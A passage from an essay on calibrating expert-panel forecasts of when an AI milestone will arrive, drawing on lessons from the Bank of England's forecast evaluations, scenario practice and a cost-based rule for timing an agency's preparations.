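The last two rows use the same evidence and differ only in judgment, so the choice between 12% and 17% is not robust. The broader conclusion is fairly robust, because both rows give a chance of arrival within two years that is roughly three or four times the panel's own figure.

Nearly all of that difference comes from the widening factor. Changing only the trend's weight, from a half to a quarter, would raise the chance from 17% to 18%. The weight matters more when the two forecasts are further apart. If the trend forecast had been two years, the chance would be 33% with half weight and 26% with a quarter.

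### When to move the median

Also subtracting a year or two from the panel's median is risky, even though most graded AI forecasts from recent years predicted slower progress than occurred. The Bank of England's evaluation of its own forecasts shows why. The table gives the average error of its two-year forecasts, in percentage points.

| | 2015–19 | 2022–25 | 2022–25, after correcting for the 2015–19 error |
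|---|---|---|---|
| Wage growth | 0.8 too high | 3.1 too low | 3.9 too low |
| Unemployment | 0.8 too high | 0.5 too high | 0.3 too low |

Correcting for the old error would have improved the unemployment forecasts and made the wage forecasts worse. Nobody could have known in 2022 which forecasts it would improve. Since late 2024, even the unemployment error has reversed, with unemployment higher than the Bank expected.

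The Bank warns that a few large shocks can make sound forecasts look biased. The statistical models it uses for comparison also underestimated inflation and wage growth after 2020. AI forecasters have been judged mostly on one period of accelerating progress, which they underestimated, while the field's founders expected progress too soon. The panelists know that recent forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, and they may have already moved their dates earlier. If so, a reader who subtracts two more years is correcting the same error twice.

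The simplest reason to move the median is evidence that the panel didn't have. For example, if its members relied on old test results, and newer ones show that AI is half a year further along the trend than they assumed, the median should move from 5 years to 4.5.

A long run of misses in one direction can also justify an adjustment if surprises don't explain them. Bernanke calls such a run a particularly strong signal that forecasters should rethink their model of the economy. To check whether surprises explain the misses, he suggests recalculating old forecasts with the actual values of outside assumptions, such as energy prices. Any error that remains must come from something else, such as the model or the forecasters' judgment.

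An AI panel could do the same if its members also forecast computing power and spending. Suppose they expected too little of both. If correcting those inputs would have made their past milestone forecasts accurate, the panel only needs better input forecasts. If the milestone forecasts would still have been too late, the members underestimate what a given amount of computing achieves, which is a reason to move the median date earlier.

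Finding the cause of an error also shows what to fix. Taylor noted that inflation was persistently lower than the Bank forecast from February 2025 to February 2026. He blamed part of this on the Bank's use of market interest rates, which he thought were higher than the rates investors expected. To bring forecast inflation near its target despite such high rates, the Bank had in effect assumed extra demand that never appeared. He favors a different interest rate assumption, which would address the cause of the errors rather than just subtract their average.

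In the worked example, adding the trend moved the median from 5 years to 4.3. That step is legitimate because the trend is a second forecast with its own evidence, whereas an adjustment for past slowness assumes that a past error will recur.

### Scenarios beside a central forecast

Even a well-adjusted distribution doesn't show how a government's choices would change the outcome. Bernanke criticized the Bank's central forecast for a similar reason. A committee has to compare the likely results of several policies to choose one, and it can't do that with a single forecast. He recommended that the Bank regularly prepare scenarios, which are forecasts based on different assumptions about policy, outside events or how the economy works. He also recommended publishing the most informative ones and giving the central forecast less prominence.

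The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all 12 of his recommendations. *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting changes. The central forecast used to represent the committee's "best collective judgement", but now a majority only has to agree that it is a reasonable baseline. Since November 2025, the minutes have also had space for each member to explain their own view.

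Bernanke wanted the Bank to drop its fan charts, but it has kept them for now. It bases them only on past forecast errors and describes in words whether the risks are mainly upward or downward. This keeps past errors separate from current worries, but the committee no longer publishes a numerical judgment about lopsided risks that anyone could grade.

The energy shock of 2026 tested the new approach. The Bank of England's April report had three scenarios and no central forecast. Inflation peaked at a little over 3.5% in two of them and at over 6% in the third. By November the Bank had restored a central projection, in which inflation reaches about 5% in mid-2027. That figure lies between the peaks in the April scenarios.

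The Bank published its April scenarios without probabilities. Taylor argues that scenarios complement a central forecast but can't supply a probability distribution, and he suggests publishing guidance on how likely each one is. He also points out that the April scenarios varied both the energy shock and how strongly it spreads to wages and other prices. Three levels of each make nine combinations, but the Bank published only three, so readers couldn't easily separate the two effects. AI scenarios that pair fast progress with fast adoption also make it hard to separate the effects of each.

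Sarma and colleagues put less emphasis on probabilities. They compare AI forecasts to defense contingencies, which planners prepare for without first agreeing how likely each one is, and they advise governments to prepare for AI futures that are plausible, consequential and demanding. This is good advice for deciding which plans to draft, since drafting costs little. But carrying out every plan would be expensive, and a government choosing among expensive preparations needs at least rough probabilities. The three trend cases in the worked example are simple scenarios with probabilities attached.

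### What a standing AI panel could copy

The Bank of England also publishes explanations of its errors. Abiry and colleagues say that its policy reports included a review of recent forecast errors in most years for more than a decade. In January 2026 the Bank published a separate evaluation of ten years of forecasts, in which it tried to distinguish errors caused by unforeseeable events from those caused by its own models and judgments. It found, for example, that energy prices and other global shocks could broadly explain the peak in inflation but not why inflation stayed high afterwards. The Bank has since changed how its models treat energy and how quickly interest rates take effect in them. Its February policy report discussed the findings alongside its new forecasts.

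A standing AI panel, such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, could adopt the same habit if it collected the right material from the start. Four practices would make its record easier to learn from.

The wording of the questions should stay the same from round to round. When a question becomes obsolete, the panel can ask the old and new versions together for a few rounds, so that the effect of the new wording isn't mistaken for a change in members' views. Bernanke also criticized the Bank for starting each forecast from the previous one, which can make forecasters slow to recognize a fundamental change. A panel could test for this by showing only a random half of its members their previous answers.

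The panel should store each member's full distribution with its date, and never alter it. If the panel keeps only medians, it can't later calculate a widening factor. The Bank's evaluation software came with a dataset of about two million records.

As a benchmark, each round should include a trend forecast made by a rule written down beforehand, using only the data available that day. The Bank has published its evaluation code so that outsiders can check the results or grade their own forecasts.

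**Short-range indicators chosen in advance.** Sarma and colleagues suggest events that should trigger a reassessment of long timelines, such as AI completing multiweek software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Members should also say beforehand how much each event would change their forecasts. Suppose they give a 17% chance that the milestone arrives by a fixed date. They think an early indicator has a 30% chance of appearing by next year, and that it would raise their forecast to 35%. Then its absence must lower the forecast to about 9%, because

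0.3 × 35% + 0.7 × 9% = 17%

Members contradict themselves if they say they would raise their forecast if the indicator appeared but wouldn't lower it if it didn't. Asking them in advance exposes the contradiction and makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result later.

### When a decision depends on the median

Suppose an agency is planning a center to handle the problems that the AI milestone will bring. If the center opens too early, it sits idle at a cost of $1 million a year. If it opens too late, each year of delay does some amount of damage. Opening slightly later saves idle costs if the milestone has not yet arrived, and adds damage if it has. The two effects balance on the date when

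chance that the milestone has arrived = yearly cost of being early ÷ (yearly cost of being early + yearly cost of being late)

If a year's delay also costs $1 million, the right-hand side is 50% and the agency should aim for the median. If it costs $9 million, the right-hand side is 10% and the agency should aim for the early end of the 80% range.

| Forecast used | Best opening date if delay costs $1 million a year | If delay costs $9 million a year |
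|---|---|---|
| Panel's own forecast | 5 years from now | 2.5 years |
| Fully adjusted | 4.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Milder version | 4.8 years | 1.8 years |

The adjustments hardly matter when the costs are equal, and the agency could then have used the panel's median unadjusted, but they can change the decision when delay is expensive. Suppose the center takes two years to build. On the panel's own forecast, the agency could wait six months before starting. On either adjusted forecast, the best opening date is less than two years away, so the agency should start now. Choosing between the two adjusted forecasts requires judgment, but both lead to the same decision here.

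The time needed to respond matters as much as the forecast. The Bank's November report discusses the same problem for interest rates. If rate changes work quickly, the Bank can wait for evidence that high energy prices are spreading to wages and other prices. But it is unsure how quickly rate changes work, and it judged that acting early may be the more robust strategy. That month it raised its rate from 3.75% to 4%, although it had seen only limited evidence that energy prices were affecting wages and other prices.

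An agency that could open its center within three months could also wait for one of the panel's indicators to appear. An agency that needs two years to build its center can use an indicator only if it appears at least two years before the milestone.
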